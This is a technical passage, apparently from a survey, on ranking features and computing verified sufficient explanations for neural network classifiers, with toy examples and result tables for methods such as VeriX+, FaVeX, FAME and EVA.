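The original toy input has three minimal explanations, {1, 5}, {2, 5} and {3, 4, 5}. Scoring each pixel by the fraction of explanations that contain it gives (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1). If we instead divide one point equally among the pixels in each explanation and average over the three explanations, the scores are about (0.167, 0.167, 0.111, 0.111, 0.444). Like νSHAP, this weighting distinguishes pixels 1 and 2 from pixels 3 and 4.

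Counting explanations can misrank features when one feature has many substitutes. Suppose we replace pixel 4 with ten bright pixels, and the model uses only the brightest of them. Each of the ten forms a minimal explanation with pixels 3 and 5, so pixel 3 now occurs in ten of the twelve minimal explanations and pixel 1 in only one. Both counting rules then score pixel 3 far higher than pixel 1, although pixel 1 still needs only pixel 5 to guarantee the prediction. νSHAP still scores pixel 1 slightly higher, at 0.084 against 0.078 for pixel 3.

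Marques-Silva and colleagues cite alternative scores from 2024 by Biradar and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues, but object that these are not Shapley values and can also give unsatisfactory results. The practical obstacle is that the number of minimal explanations can grow exponentially with the number of features. Izza and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand*, present algorithms that list the explanations of a neural network within ε, and name importance scores as one use for the list. The algorithms call a tool that searches for adversarial examples while some features stay fixed. They find one contrastive explanation by binary search instead of testing the features one by one. This makes each explanation faster to find, but a complete count still requires finding all of them.

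### Comparisons of SHAP and νSHAP

Marques-Silva and colleagues compared the two rankings on eleven datasets, using 50 inputs from each tabular dataset and 20 MNIST digits. They recorded the altered inputs that SHAP generated and used them as the sample for nuSHAP. The overlap in the table compares the top five features in each ranking, with most of the weight on the first three. It ranges from 0 for rankings with no features in common to 1 for identical rankings.

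| Dataset | Features | Model | Mean overlap | SHAP (seconds) | nuSHAP (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iris | 4 | decision tree | 0.84 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| mux6 | 6 | decision tree | 0.70 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| corral | 6 | logistic regression | 0.53 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| adult | 14 | logistic regression | 0.37 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| connect_4 | 42 | nearest neighbours | 0.21 | 21.7 | 4.5 |
| spectf | 44 | nearest neighbours | 0.20 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
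| spambase | 57 | nearest neighbours | 0.41 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| coil2000 | 85 | boosted trees | 0.05 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| clean1 | 166 | boosted trees | 0.12 | 6.8 | 2.7 |
| dna | 180 | boosted trees | 0.17 | 23.0 | 4.5 |
| MNIST | 784 | convolutional network | 0.00 | 281.3 | 48.9 |

The SHAP scores here are signed. Sorting them by absolute value changes most rows only slightly, although it raises the overlap for dna to 0.43. On MNIST, the only dataset tested with a neural network, no digit had an overlap above 0.06 with either sorting method.

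Marques-Silva and colleagues conclude that SHAP's rankings are misleading in almost all of the tests. The overlap measures only agreement with their own score, so low overlap counts as error only if one already accepts sufficiency as the standard. That standard is shaky for MNIST, because nuSHAP tested sufficiency for 784 pixels on an average of about 2,930 altered images. The table does show that changing the value function can replace all the top-ranked features. nuSHAP ran faster than SHAP on MNIST, but it started from samples that SHAP had already drawn, and a version with a verifier would be far slower.

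In an October 2026 study of volatility models, Afzali and colleagues treat the two scores as complementary and don't take disagreement between them as a failure of either. They explained 50 test inputs for each network. SHAP filled in missing features from 100 background examples, and νSHAP searched the same 100 for counterexamples. SHAP tended to concentrate its scores in small regions of the input grid, while νSHAP spread them widely. They infer from this contrast that the grid contains redundancy.

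The sample is another possible explanation. A background example can refute a set only if it matches the input on every feature in the set, to within 0.05 after a transformation that gives each feature a variance of about 1. If the transformed values are roughly normally distributed, at most about four of the 100 examples match on any one feature, and fewer than one, on average, matches on two. Most sets of two or more features would then pass because no example in the sample could refute them, and scores based on those sets would spread out regardless of what the network had learned. Afzali and colleagues acknowledge that sufficiency can hold vacuously in this way.

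Their retraining experiment doesn't depend on that test. They kept only the short-maturity part of the grid, which had the highest νSHAP scores, and retrained the network without the other inputs, about 67% of the total. Its average error was 0.00039, compared with 0.00046 for the full grid. They say random variation in training may explain part of the difference. SHAP also gave high scores to short maturities, so ranking by SHAP might have led to much the same selection.

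## Using a ranking to build a verified explanation

A ranking can help find a sufficient set even when its own top-ranked pixels fail the formal check. The usual algorithm uses the ranking only to choose which pixel to try next, and a verifier checks whether that pixel can vary without changing the prediction. Because of this check, a poor ranking makes the explanation longer but not false.

### The deletion algorithm

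The algorithm starts with every pixel fixed at its original value, which is trivially sufficient, and goes through the pixels one at a time. For each pixel, it calls the verifier to check whether the prediction stays the same when this pixel and all the pixels freed so far vary together within the perturbation region. If the verifier proves that it does, the pixel stays free, but if it finds a counterexample, the algorithm permanently fixes the pixel at its original value and adds it to the explanation.

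Chinneck and Dravnieks published a procedure of this kind in 1991 for finding a minimal set of conflicting constraints in a linear program. Wu and colleagues based their system VeriX on it. "Deletion" here means removing a pixel from the explanation, whereas a deletion score comes from turning the pixel black.

The traversal order is the sequence in which the algorithm tries the pixels. It usually starts with the least important ones. For the toy input over the full range, the Shapley values against black are (1.5, 1.5, 1, 1, 0), which gives the order 5, 3, 4, 1, 2 if we break ties by pixel number. The reversal scores are (0, 0, 1, 1, 5), which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. The table shows the lowest margin at each step when the current pixel and all previously freed pixels vary.

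| Step | Shapley order | Lowest margin | Decision | Reversal order | Lowest margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pixel 5 | −1.5 | keep | pixel 1 | 3.5 | free |
| 2 | pixel 3 | 2.5 | free | pixel 2 | 0.5 | free |
| 3 | pixel 4 | 1.5 | free | pixel 3 | −0.5 | keep |
| 4 | pixel 1 | 1.5 | free | pixel 4 | −0.5 | keep |
| 5 | pixel 2 | −1.5 | keep | pixel 5 | −4.5 | keep |

The Shapley order ends at {2, 5} and the reversal order at {3, 4, 5}. Both sets are sufficient and minimal.

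Wu and colleagues prove that the resulting explanation is sufficient in general, and also minimal if the verifier is complete. It is sufficient because the algorithm frees a pixel only after a proof that covers all the free pixels together. It is minimal because every kept pixel has a counterexample that changes only that pixel and pixels freed before it. Later steps can only free more pixels, so the counterexample still applies at the end, and dropping the kept pixel from the explanation would break the guarantee.

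If an incomplete verifier gives no answer, the algorithm keeps the pixel, so the explanation is still sufficient but may contain pixels that could have been freed.

### How the order selects the explanation

This algorithm can produce any minimal explanation, depending on the order in which it tries the pixels. If we try all the pixels outside the explanation first, the verifier can free them all, because the explanation is sufficient. The algorithm then keeps all the remaining pixels, because the explanation is minimal. Some order therefore leads to the smallest explanation, but finding that order is as hard as finding the smallest explanation.

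Starting with the least important pixels is a heuristic. Each freed pixel can reduce the margin, so freeing pixels with little effect first leaves more of the margin for others. The heuristic can work poorly when effects depend on each other, as with pixels 1 and 2. Reversal gives each of them a score of zero, so the algorithm frees both at the start. Together they use up 3 of the margin's 3.5 points, and the algorithm then has to keep both pixel 3 and pixel 4.

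Of the 120 possible orders, the 20 in which pixels 1 and 2 both come before pixels 3 and 4 lead to {3, 4, 5}. The other 100 lead to {1, 5} or {2, 5}, depending on which of pixels 1 and 2 comes later. A random order therefore gives 2.17 pixels on average, which is better than the 3 pixels from the reversal order.

The Shapley order does better even though it ranks pixel 5 last. Pixel 5 is necessary, so the algorithm keeps it wherever it comes in the order. The top two pixels in the ranking, {1, 2}, are not sufficient, which shows that a ranking can be a good traversal order even when it is a bad explanation.

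The order also decides between substitutes. Pixel 2 is in {2, 5} only because the algorithm tried pixel 1 first.

### Sensitivity orders and random orders

Wu and colleagues compared their sensitivity order with random orders, using reversal scores on MNIST and deletion scores on GTSRB. They ran each order with Marabou, a complete verifier, under a limit of 300 seconds per call, and again with DeepPoly, which propagates bounds without searching further. The table shows the average number of pixels in the explanation.

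| Dataset | Order | Marabou | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (ε = 5%) | sensitivity | 180.6 | 330.8 |
| MNIST (ε = 5%) | random | 294.2 | 467.4 |
| GTSRB (ε = 0.5%) | sensitivity | 357.0 | 385.2 |
| GTSRB (ε = 0.5%) | random | 383.5 | 400.2 |

With Marabou, the sensitivity order shortened explanations by 39% on MNIST but only 7% on GTSRB. Wu and colleagues also tried 100 random orders on each of the first ten MNIST test images, and the sensitivity order almost always gave a shorter explanation.

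On MNIST, the verifier mattered even more than the order. A random order with Marabou gave smaller explanations than the sensitivity order with DeepPoly. On GTSRB, ε was so small that propagating bounds was often enough, and the choice of verifier made little difference.

The sensitivity order took slightly longer, 175 seconds against 157 on MNIST and 854 against 814 on GTSRB. The scores take little compute, so the extra time probably comes mostly from the checks, which get harder as more pixels vary.

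A Shapley ranking can also serve as the order, as in the toy network. When ε is small, however, a sensitivity score has the advantage that it is computed with every other pixel at its original value, whereas most of the images used to compute a Shapley value lie far outside the perturbation region.

The direction of the order also matters. In the toy network, running the reversal order backwards (5, 4, 3, 2, 1) gives {1, 5}, which is smaller than the {3, 4, 5} from the usual direction.

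### Scores from verified bounds

Deletion and reversal often change a pixel by far more than ε, so they may measure an effect that the explanation doesn't need to guard against. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, addressed this with VeriX+. For each pixel, VeriX+ computes

score(i) = a lower bound on f_c(z), where zᵢ varies within ε of xᵢ and all other pixels keep their values

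Here f_c is the output score of the predicted class c. The bound comes from interval arithmetic or from CROWN, which tracks linear relations. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations*, the published version of the paper, that a higher lower bound means the pixel affects the output less. VeriX+ therefore tries the pixels with the highest lower bounds first.

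The next table compares the two orders on a fully connected and a convolutional network for each dataset, with ε set to 5% for MNIST and 1% for the other datasets. The search procedure was the same for both orders.

| Network | Sensitivity order (pixels) | Bound order (pixels) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 186.7 | 179.5 | 4% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 105.7 | 100.8 | 5% |
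| GTSRB, fully connected | 529.4 | 333.6 | 37% |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 569.0 | 355.8 | 37% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 588.9 | 465.8 | 21% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 664.8 | 553.5 | 17% |

Wu and colleagues suspect that the MNIST explanations were already close to the smallest possible. Another reason may be the direction in which pixels can change. Most MNIST pixels are black or white, so they can change in only one direction, which is the direction reversal tests. A mid-grey pixel in a photograph can become darker or brighter, and a bound covers both changes, while deletion tests only the darker side.

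Explanation size also depends heavily on the network and the prediction. On one MNIST network, explanations averaged 177 pixels for correct predictions and 399 for incorrect ones. On a version trained on adversarial examples, explanations for correct predictions averaged 128 pixels. Comparing orders is therefore informative only if the comparison uses the same networks and images.

### Ranking by the margin

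VeriX+ looks only at the predicted class, so it misses pixels that act by raising another class's score. De Palma and colleagues corrected this in FaVeX by using a lower bound on the margin between the predicted class and its closest rival. Pixel 5 of the toy network shows the difference, because it affects only the score for B. These are the exact bounds at ε = 0.4:

| Score | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Explanation |
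|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX+ (score for A) | 5 | 5 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 5 | {3, 4} |
| FaVeX (margin) | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 1.5 | {5} |

With the VeriX+ scores, the algorithm frees pixels 1, 2 and 5 first, which leaves a margin of 0.3. It then has to keep pixels 3 and 4. With the FaVeX scores, it frees pixels 1 to 4 and keeps only pixel 5.

Unlike the attributions discussed so far, a pixel's FaVeX score comes with a guarantee. If the bound on the margin is positive, changing that pixel alone by at most ε cannot alter the prediction. The guarantee does not cover joint changes. All five bounds above are positive, but the margin can fall to −0.5 when all five pixels vary together.

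De Palma and colleagues compared four orders, using the same search algorithm for each. They computed the FaVeX scores with either α-CROWN, which gives tight linear bounds, or interval arithmetic. The table shows the average number of pixels per explanation, over 100 images for the fully connected networks, ten for the smaller convolutional network and three for the larger one.

| Network | Dataset | VeriX | VeriX+ | FaVeX, α-CROWN | FaVeX, intervals |
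|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hidden layers of 10 | MNIST | 91.3 | 72.1 | 79.9 | 70.9 |
| 2 hidden layers of 10 | GTSRB | 737.0 | 357.3 | 352.3 | 355.5 |
| 2 hidden layers of 50 | MNIST | 94.0 | 77.5 | 102.4 | 82.7 |
| 2 hidden layers of 50 | GTSRB | 851.6 | 289.6 | 287.0 | 287.3 |
| 2 hidden layers of 50 | CIFAR-10 | 310.6 | 222.7 | 204.2 | 221.0 |
| Convolutional, 3 layers | MNIST | 282.8 | 247.4 | 289.9 | 254.7 |
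| Convolutional, 3 layers | CIFAR-10 | 765.5 | 468.9 | 462.1 | 466.4 |
| Convolutional, 7 layers | MNIST | 547.0 | 429.3 | 552.3 | 456.7 |
| Convolutional, 7 layers | CIFAR-10 | 945.0 | 735.7 | 733.3 | 729.3 |

The VeriX+ order gave smaller explanations than the VeriX order in all nine cases, and the difference was large on GTSRB and CIFAR-10. Switching from the class score to the margin had a much smaller effect. One of the two FaVeX orders was best in six cases, but its lead over VeriX+ was at most 8%. VeriX+ was best in three of the four MNIST cases.

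Tighter bounds didn't reliably improve the order either. On MNIST, the α-CROWN order was always worse than the interval order, and in three of four cases it was also worse than the original VeriX order. The toy network may show why. Over the full range, its exact margin bounds are (3.5, 3.5, 2.5, 2.5, −1.5), which lead to {3, 4, 5}. Interval arithmetic on the version of the network that computes x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2) gives pixel 2 a bound of only 0.5, because it ignores the link between the two terms. Pixel 2 then comes after pixels 3 and 4 in the order, and the algorithm ends at {2, 5}. Even an exact score can't capture a joint effect if it covers one pixel at a time, and here the looser bound happens to separate two substitutes that have the same exact bound.

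The VeriX+ and FaVeX comparisons show that bound-based orders beat the simpler sensitivity order. Neither comparison includes a random or a Shapley order, so they do not show how much either kind of order improves on an arbitrary one.

### Testing pixels in batches

The basic algorithm needs one verifier call per pixel, or 784 for an MNIST digit. VeriX+ uses a form of binary search to make fewer calls. It tests half of the pixels at once, frees them all if the verifier finds a proof, and otherwise splits them into smaller batches. In the toy example with the Shapley order, after the algorithm has kept pixel 5, a single check could free pixels 3, 4 and 1 together.

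With the same order and a verifier that settles every query, this gives the same explanation as checking one pixel at a time. If every pixel can vary, two calls are enough. If every pixel has to stay fixed, Wu and colleagues' formula gives 1,295 calls for 784 pixels, more than the basic algorithm needs. A good order makes the explanation smaller, and it also saves time because it puts the pixels that can vary next to each other.

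VeriX+ also compares the predicted class with the most probable alternatives first, since those are most likely to produce a counterexample. On the convolutional GTSRB network, this cut the average time per explanation from 1,898 to 1,313 seconds. Binary search reduced it to 394 seconds, and the bound-based order to 251.

QuickXplain, an alternative search method, changes the order during the search. On the fully connected GTSRB network, it shrank explanations from 529 pixels to 485 when it started from the sensitivity order. With the bound-based order, it saved only 0.2 pixels on average and took about 30% longer.

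FaVeX starts with binary search but switches to single pixels once a check on one pixel fails. It also reuses work between checks. For example, it starts its search for a counterexample at the image that came closest to changing the prediction last time, and varies only the new pixel. On the smallest MNIST network, De Palma and colleagues measured 183 seconds for the basic algorithm, 65 for binary search and 21 for FaVeX, and explanations averaged 70.9 pixels with all three. On the seven-layer MNIST network, the basic algorithm took 7,980 seconds, binary search 9,165 and FaVeX 4,447. Binary search was slower than the basic algorithm there because explanations were so large that few batches could vary.

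### When the verifier runs out of time

On large networks, many checks end without an answer. De Palma and colleagues ran the standard algorithm on the seven-layer network, which has about 230,000 ReLUs, with a limit of 60 seconds per check. The MNIST explanations averaged 452 pixels and took about four hours each. The verifier found no counterexamples, so every pixel was in the explanation only because a check had timed out.

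They solve this by sorting the kept pixels into two groups. If a check times out, the pixel goes into a group of unknowns, which continue to vary in all later checks. This enlarges the region and makes counterexamples easier to find. If the verifier finds one, the current pixel goes into a second group, the counterfactuals. Fixing both groups still guarantees the prediction.

On the same three images, explanations grew only slightly, to 457 pixels on average, of which 207 had a counterexample. The time fell to about 74 minutes. These counterexamples may rely on changes to unknown pixels, which are fixed in the explanation, so they show that changing a pixel can help overturn the prediction, but not that the pixel is necessary to the explanation.

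In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan and colleagues instead speed up each check by running it on a smaller network. They merge neurons that behave alike and add the possible error to the bounds, so a proof for the smaller network also holds for the original. If the check fails, they test the counterexample on the original network. If it holds there too, the pixel has to stay fixed. Otherwise, the smaller network was too coarse, so they split some of the merged neurons and try again.

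If both process features in the same order, this method ends at the same explanation as the basic algorithm, but it gives a smaller explanation when stopped early. After 100 seconds on MNIST, its explanations contained 204 pixels on average, compared with 409 for the basic algorithm. Any pixel that an algorithm hasn't reached stays in the explanation.

### FAME and the attempt to do without an order

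Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, object that choosing a good order requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation should reveal. Any order gives a sound explanation, but this circularity limits how small the explanation gets. Their system, FAME, frees pixels in large batches without fixing an order in advance.

Testing each pixel separately and freeing all those that pass would be unsound. In the toy network, pixels 1, 2 and 3 each pass over the full range, but the margin can fall to −0.5 if all three vary. FAME therefore limits their combined effect. It uses CROWN to find a linear upper bound on each rival class's score minus the predicted class's score. If this bound is b_k at the original image for rival k, and freeing pixel j can raise it by at most c_kj, then FAME can free a whole set F of pixels when

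b_k + Σ_{j in F} c_kj ≤ 0 for every rival class k

In the toy network, max(x1, x2) is at least x1, so B's score minus A's is at most −3·x1 − x3 − x4 + 5·x5 + 1.5. This bound is −3.5 at the original input, so it can rise by 3.5 before reaching zero. Letting pixels 1 to 5 vary over their full range raises it by up to 3, 0, 1, 1 and 5, respectively. Freeing pixels 2, 3 and 4 together raises it by at most 2, and the remaining 1.5 is too little to free pixel 1 or pixel 5. This single calculation therefore gives {1, 5}, one of the two smallest explanations.

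When there are several rival classes, each has its own budget, and freeing as many pixels as possible is a knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. FAME uses a greedy method instead. It calculates the largest share of any budget that each pixel would use, and repeatedly frees the pixel for which that share is smallest. In a single round, this was 9 to 12 times faster than an exact solver, and the explanations were on average fewer than nine pixels larger than the solver's.

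The linear bounds become loose when all pixels can vary at once, so FAME first computes them over images in which at most m pixels change. This is enough to certify a batch of up to m pixels. After freeing a batch, FAME recomputes the bounds over images in which those pixels and a limited number of others change, and looks for another batch. Finally, it tests the remaining pixels individually.

FAME still relies partly on ranking. Its greedy method sorts pixels by a score, although it updates the scores after each batch and certifies the pixels jointly. The individual tests at the end also follow a traversal order, as does an optional run of VeriX+ that makes the explanation truly minimal.

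Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VeriX+ on four networks from the VeriX+ experiments. The table gives average explanation sizes and times.

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280.2 pixels (13.9 s) | 225.1 (8.8 s) | 224.4 (13.7 s) |
| MNIST, convolutional | 159.8 (56.7 s) | 122.1 (5.6 s) | 113.5 (33.8 s) |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313.4 (56.2 s) | 332.7 (5.3 s) | 332.7 (9.3 s) |
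| GTSRB, convolutional | 338.3 (185.0 s) | 322.4 (7.4 s) | 322.4 (138.1 s) |

FAME was faster on all four networks. Its explanations were smaller on three of them and 6% larger on the fully connected GTSRB network, although Boumazouza and colleagues describe the gains as consistent.

The reductions in explanation size on MNIST also depend on the baseline. For the same two networks and the same ε, explanations in the VeriX+ experiments averaged 179.5 and 100.8 pixels, smaller than the combined method's 224.4 and 113.5. The two studies may have used different images or settings, so the speed advantage is better established than the reduction in size.

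FAME also produced explanations for a small residual network on CIFAR-10, where VeriX+ ran out of time or memory. At ε = 2/255, a single round freed only about 5 of the 1,024 pixels because the bounds were too loose. Repeated rounds took about 32 minutes per image and freed 476 pixels on average, which left more than half of the image in the explanation.

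## Guarantees weaker than a full proof

FAME took about half an hour per image on a small residual network, and complete proofs are still infeasible for much larger classifiers. For these larger networks, researchers either give weaker guarantees about an explanation or change the network to make guarantees easier to give.

### Keeping the prediction most of the time

Sufficiency can be relaxed by replacing "every value of the complement" with "most values". Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, define a set S as δ-sufficient for the input x if

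Pr[ h(z) = h(x) | z_S = x_S ] ≥ δ

where z comes from a chosen distribution. With δ = 1 this is ordinary sufficiency, apart from exceptions with zero probability. With δ = 0.95 and uniformly random pixels, pixel 5 of the toy network is enough on its own, as it was for Anchors.

Under this definition, holding more pixels can make an explanation worse. Suppose pixel 4 is dark, so the input is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0). Holding pixel 5 alone still keeps the prediction for 95.4% of completions. If we also hold pixel 4, the share drops to 88.0%, because pixel 4 is fixed at its worst value for class A. We therefore can't test for minimality by removing one feature at a time, because a much smaller subset may satisfy the guarantee even when every one-feature removal breaks it.

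This weaker guarantee makes small explanations harder to find. Bassan, Huang and Katz note that finding a subset-minimal δ-sufficient set is NP-hard even for decision trees, where the strict version can be solved in polynomial time. For neural networks with d features, *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) cites a proof that it is NP-hard even to come within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest set, for any α > 0. The whole input is at most d times as large as the smallest set, so unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a result much better than returning the whole input.

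### What 1,000 random completions establish

Testing a given set is much easier. Suppose we hold its pixels fixed, fill in the others at random 1,000 times, and the prediction never changes. If a share p of all completions changed the prediction, we would see this result with probability (1 − p)^1000. For p = 0.003 this is 0.997^1000 ≈ 4.96%, so we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of completions change the prediction.

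To show that the failure rate is at most p, with a probability of at most q of being wrong, we need

N ≥ ln(q) / ln(1 − p)

samples without a failure, a formula that Jin, Xue and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, use for their certificates. For p = 0.003 and q = 0.05 it gives 998. The number of pixels does not appear in the formula, so the test costs the same number of runs for a large image as for a small one. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million samples.

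Some completions may still change the prediction. The toy set {3, 5} fails for one completion in 216, and 1,000 samples would find a failure with 99% probability. But suppose pixel 4 has the notch from before, only a tenth as wide, so that the pixel's contribution falls by up to 4 points only when its value is between 0.4995 and 0.5005. The set {1, 5} then fails for about 0.04% of completions, and 1,000 samples miss all of these 69% of the time, even though anyone who can set pixel 4 to 0.5 can change the prediction every time.

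The calculation also assumes that we chose the set before drawing the samples. If a search tries 100 sets that each have a failure rate of 0.3%, about five will pass by luck.

### Revealing more of the image

In *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) keep the top-ranked features and set all others to zero. They call the explanation stable if restoring any of the other features to their original values leaves the predicted class unchanged. In one example, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, identifies a goldfish from the quarter of the image with the highest SHAP scores, but adding a single patch changes the prediction to "axolotl".

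Stability tests only what happens when hidden features are revealed, so each hidden pixel is either zero or its original value. Sufficiency over the full range lets hidden pixels take any value in that range. Every sufficient set is therefore also stable, but a stable set need not be sufficient. The table compares four sets in the toy network.

| Pixels held | Uniform random completions that keep A | Stable | Sufficient over the full range |
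|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 5} | 100% | yes | yes |
| {3, 5} | 99.5% | no | no |
| {1, 2, 3, 4} | 70% | yes | no |
| {1, 2} | 50% | yes | no |

Pixels 1 and 2 rank as the top two by Shapley value against a black baseline, and they form a stable set even though half of the random completions change the prediction. Revealing the dark pixel 5 changes nothing, so a stability certificate, like a black baseline, can miss the importance of a dark pixel. The set {3, 5} is not stable because the network predicts B from those two pixels alone but switches to A when we reveal pixel 1.

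### Smoothing by random masking

Checking stability directly requires trying every combination of hidden features, which is 2⁴⁸ images if 48 patches are hidden. Xue and colleagues avoid this with multiplicative smoothing (MuS), which replaces the classifier with an average of its class probabilities over many masked copies of the input. Each copy keeps each feature with probability λ.

Revealing one more feature makes a difference only in the copies that keep it, so it moves each average by at most λ. The leading class can lose λ while its rival gains λ. If their averages are p_A and p_B, the class stays the same when we reveal up to

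r = (p_A − p_B) / (2λ)

further features. With λ = 1/8 and averages of 0.75 and 0.15, r is 2.4, so revealing any two features is safe. The gap can't exceed 1, which limits r to 4 for λ = 1/8 and to 1 for λ = 1/2. The same formula, applied to the complete image, gives the number of unselected features that we can hide without changing the class.

With independent masks, an exact average would take 2ⁿ runs. Xue and colleagues instead use 64 linked masks, which still keep each feature with probability λ. The average is exact, so the certificate has no sampling error. Each prediction takes 64 runs of the network.

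They tested MuS on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with a vision transformer and the convolutional network ResNet50, and on tweets with the language model RoBERTa. They divided each photograph into 64 patches, so even the largest possible certificate at λ = 1/8 covers adding only 6% of the image. When they searched for counterexamples, the predicted class often stayed the same after changes to as much as half of the input, which suggests that the certificates are very conservative. Certificates tended to require the fewest patches with SHAP rankings and the most with plain gradients, but the differences were small.

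Stronger smoothing also lowers accuracy, especially for ResNet50. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, which Xue and colleagues also fine-tuned on masked inputs. It does not cover the original network.

### Stability rates

Jin and colleagues keep the original network and give up the exact guarantee. Their stability rate is the probability that the class stays the same when we reveal a random selection of up to r more features. They estimate it by sampling, and the estimate is within e of the true rate, with probability at least 1 − q, if the number of samples is at least

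N = ln(2/q) / (2e²)

For e = q = 0.1 this gives 150 runs per explanation. If all 150 samples keep the class, the failure rate is below about 1.5% with 90% confidence by the earlier formula. Jin and colleagues say a result without failures certifies "hard" stability, which they define as allowing no exceptions, but a rare exception can still exist.

They applied this to 2,000 ImageNet photographs, each divided into 196 patches, and kept the top quarter. On the image classifiers, LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than the gradient-based methods, and all of them did better than random selection. On RoBERTa, the methods had similar stability rates.

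A stability rate mostly measures the effect of adding close to r patches, because most selections of up to r patches are near that size. With 147 hidden patches and r = 10, about 93% of the samples reveal exactly ten, so a high rate is hardly evidence about adding a single patch. Jin and colleagues mention a stricter variant that takes the lowest rate over all sizes from 1 to r.

The stability rate also uses the prediction for the masked image as its reference, and that prediction may already be wrong. With only pixel 5 visible, the toy network predicts B. Revealing at most one more pixel keeps that prediction in three of five cases, so the wrong class has a stability rate of 60%. Users should therefore first check that the selected features alone reproduce the original prediction.

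Mild smoothing, with λ at 0.5 or above, often raised the stability rates with little loss of accuracy. Jin and colleagues caution that their certificates are statistical and may not be enough where an adversary could choose the features.

### EVA and verified bounds

Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis*, return to continuous changes of at most ε. Their method, EVA, scores each region of an image with verified bounds. It starts from the adversarial overlap, the largest amount by which a rival class can beat the predicted class anywhere in the perturbation region. The score of a region u is

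EVA(u) = overlap when every pixel can vary − overlap when u is fixed

For two classes, the overlap is the lowest margin with its sign reversed. In the toy network over the full range, the overlap is 6.5 when every pixel can vary and 1.5 when pixel 5 is fixed, so pixel 5 scores 5. The complete list is

(3, 3, 1, 1, 5)

and the top two pixels, {1, 5} or {2, 5}, are sufficient. EVA does well here because it fixes one pixel while all the others vary, so each score reflects joint changes. FaVeX does the reverse and varies one pixel at a time.

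The top-ranked set is still not guaranteed to be sufficient. If we again raise the constant in the score for B to 3.2, the EVA scores stay the same, but the top three pixels, {1, 2, 5}, are not sufficient.

Computing the exact overlap takes too much computation for most networks, so EVA uses an upper bound from bound propagation, as VeriSHAP does for Shapley values. The difference between two upper bounds is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true difference, so it doesn't certify the score. But if the bound on the overlap is negative when u is fixed, this proves that u is a sufficient explanation within ε.

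Fel and colleagues divided each image into a 12 × 12 grid and scored the cells. On MNIST, with ε = 0.5, EVA had the best area under the deletion curve (0.089, against 0.185 for the next best method) and the best area under the insertion curve (0.736, against 0.633). EVA produced 500 explanations in 1.3 seconds, while Greedy-AS, which relies on adversarial attacks, took 335 seconds. Greedy-AS did slightly better on a test based on finding the nearest adversarial example among changes to the top-ranked pixels. On CIFAR-10, EVA took 13 seconds and Greedy-AS took 4,618.

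An ablation in the paper's extended version replaces the bounds with random samples. On MNIST, this lowered the insertion area to 0.621 and took about 11 times as long. However, the sampled version did slightly better on the nearest-adversarial-example test. Tighter bounds improved deletion and insertion results on MNIST, but in FaVeX they did not reliably improve the traversal order.

These bounds took too much computation for the ImageNet network, VGG-16, so Fel and colleagues estimated the range of a late layer from random perturbations and propagated bounds only through the rest of the network. Sampling can miss extreme values, so the method no longer guarantees that the search covers the whole region. This version took about 65 seconds per image.

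### Training a network to select its own explanation

*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) introduces sufficient subset training (SST), which gives the network an extra output that assigns each feature a number between 0 and 1. The features at or above 0.5 form the explanation.

Each training step runs the network twice. The first run produces a prediction and a set of features. The second run keeps those features and replaces the others. One penalty applies if the prediction changes, and another keeps the set small. The replacement values can come from a fixed baseline, random sampling, or an adversarial attack that changes the other features by at most ε to try to overturn the prediction.

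For the attack version with ε = 0.12, Bassan, Eliav and Gur trained a small fully connected network on MNIST, a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 on ImageNet. They compared the results with three methods applied to ordinarily trained networks, including a gradient-guided search. The table shows the average share of the image that an explanation included, then faithfulness, which is the share of explanations that survived the attack.

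| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 9.0%, 97.5% | 20.9%, 86.5% | 20.3%, 88.9% |
| SIS | 2.4%, 98.1% | 0.9%, 84.6% | 0.2%, 77.3% |
| Gradient search | 40.4%, 97.6% | 60.7%, 92.4% | 79.0%, 90.9% |
| SST | 1.4%, 99.3% | 13.0%, 90.4% | 0.5%, 80.9% |

Compared with ordinary training, accuracy rose by 0.15 percentage points on MNIST and fell by 1.96 on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 on ImageNet.

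An attack can miss a counterexample, so these percentages are upper bounds on the share of explanations that are sufficient within ε. This is one reason Anchors and SIS do so much better here than in the formal checks, which also used different networks.

The MNIST result provides little information about the selected pixels. An explanation of 1.4% contains about 11 of the 784 pixels, so the attack could change nearly the whole image, yet it failed on 99% of the digits. The network must be robust to such changes almost regardless of which pixels it selects, and selecting no pixels might have worked nearly as well. Training against attacks probably contributes to that robustness.

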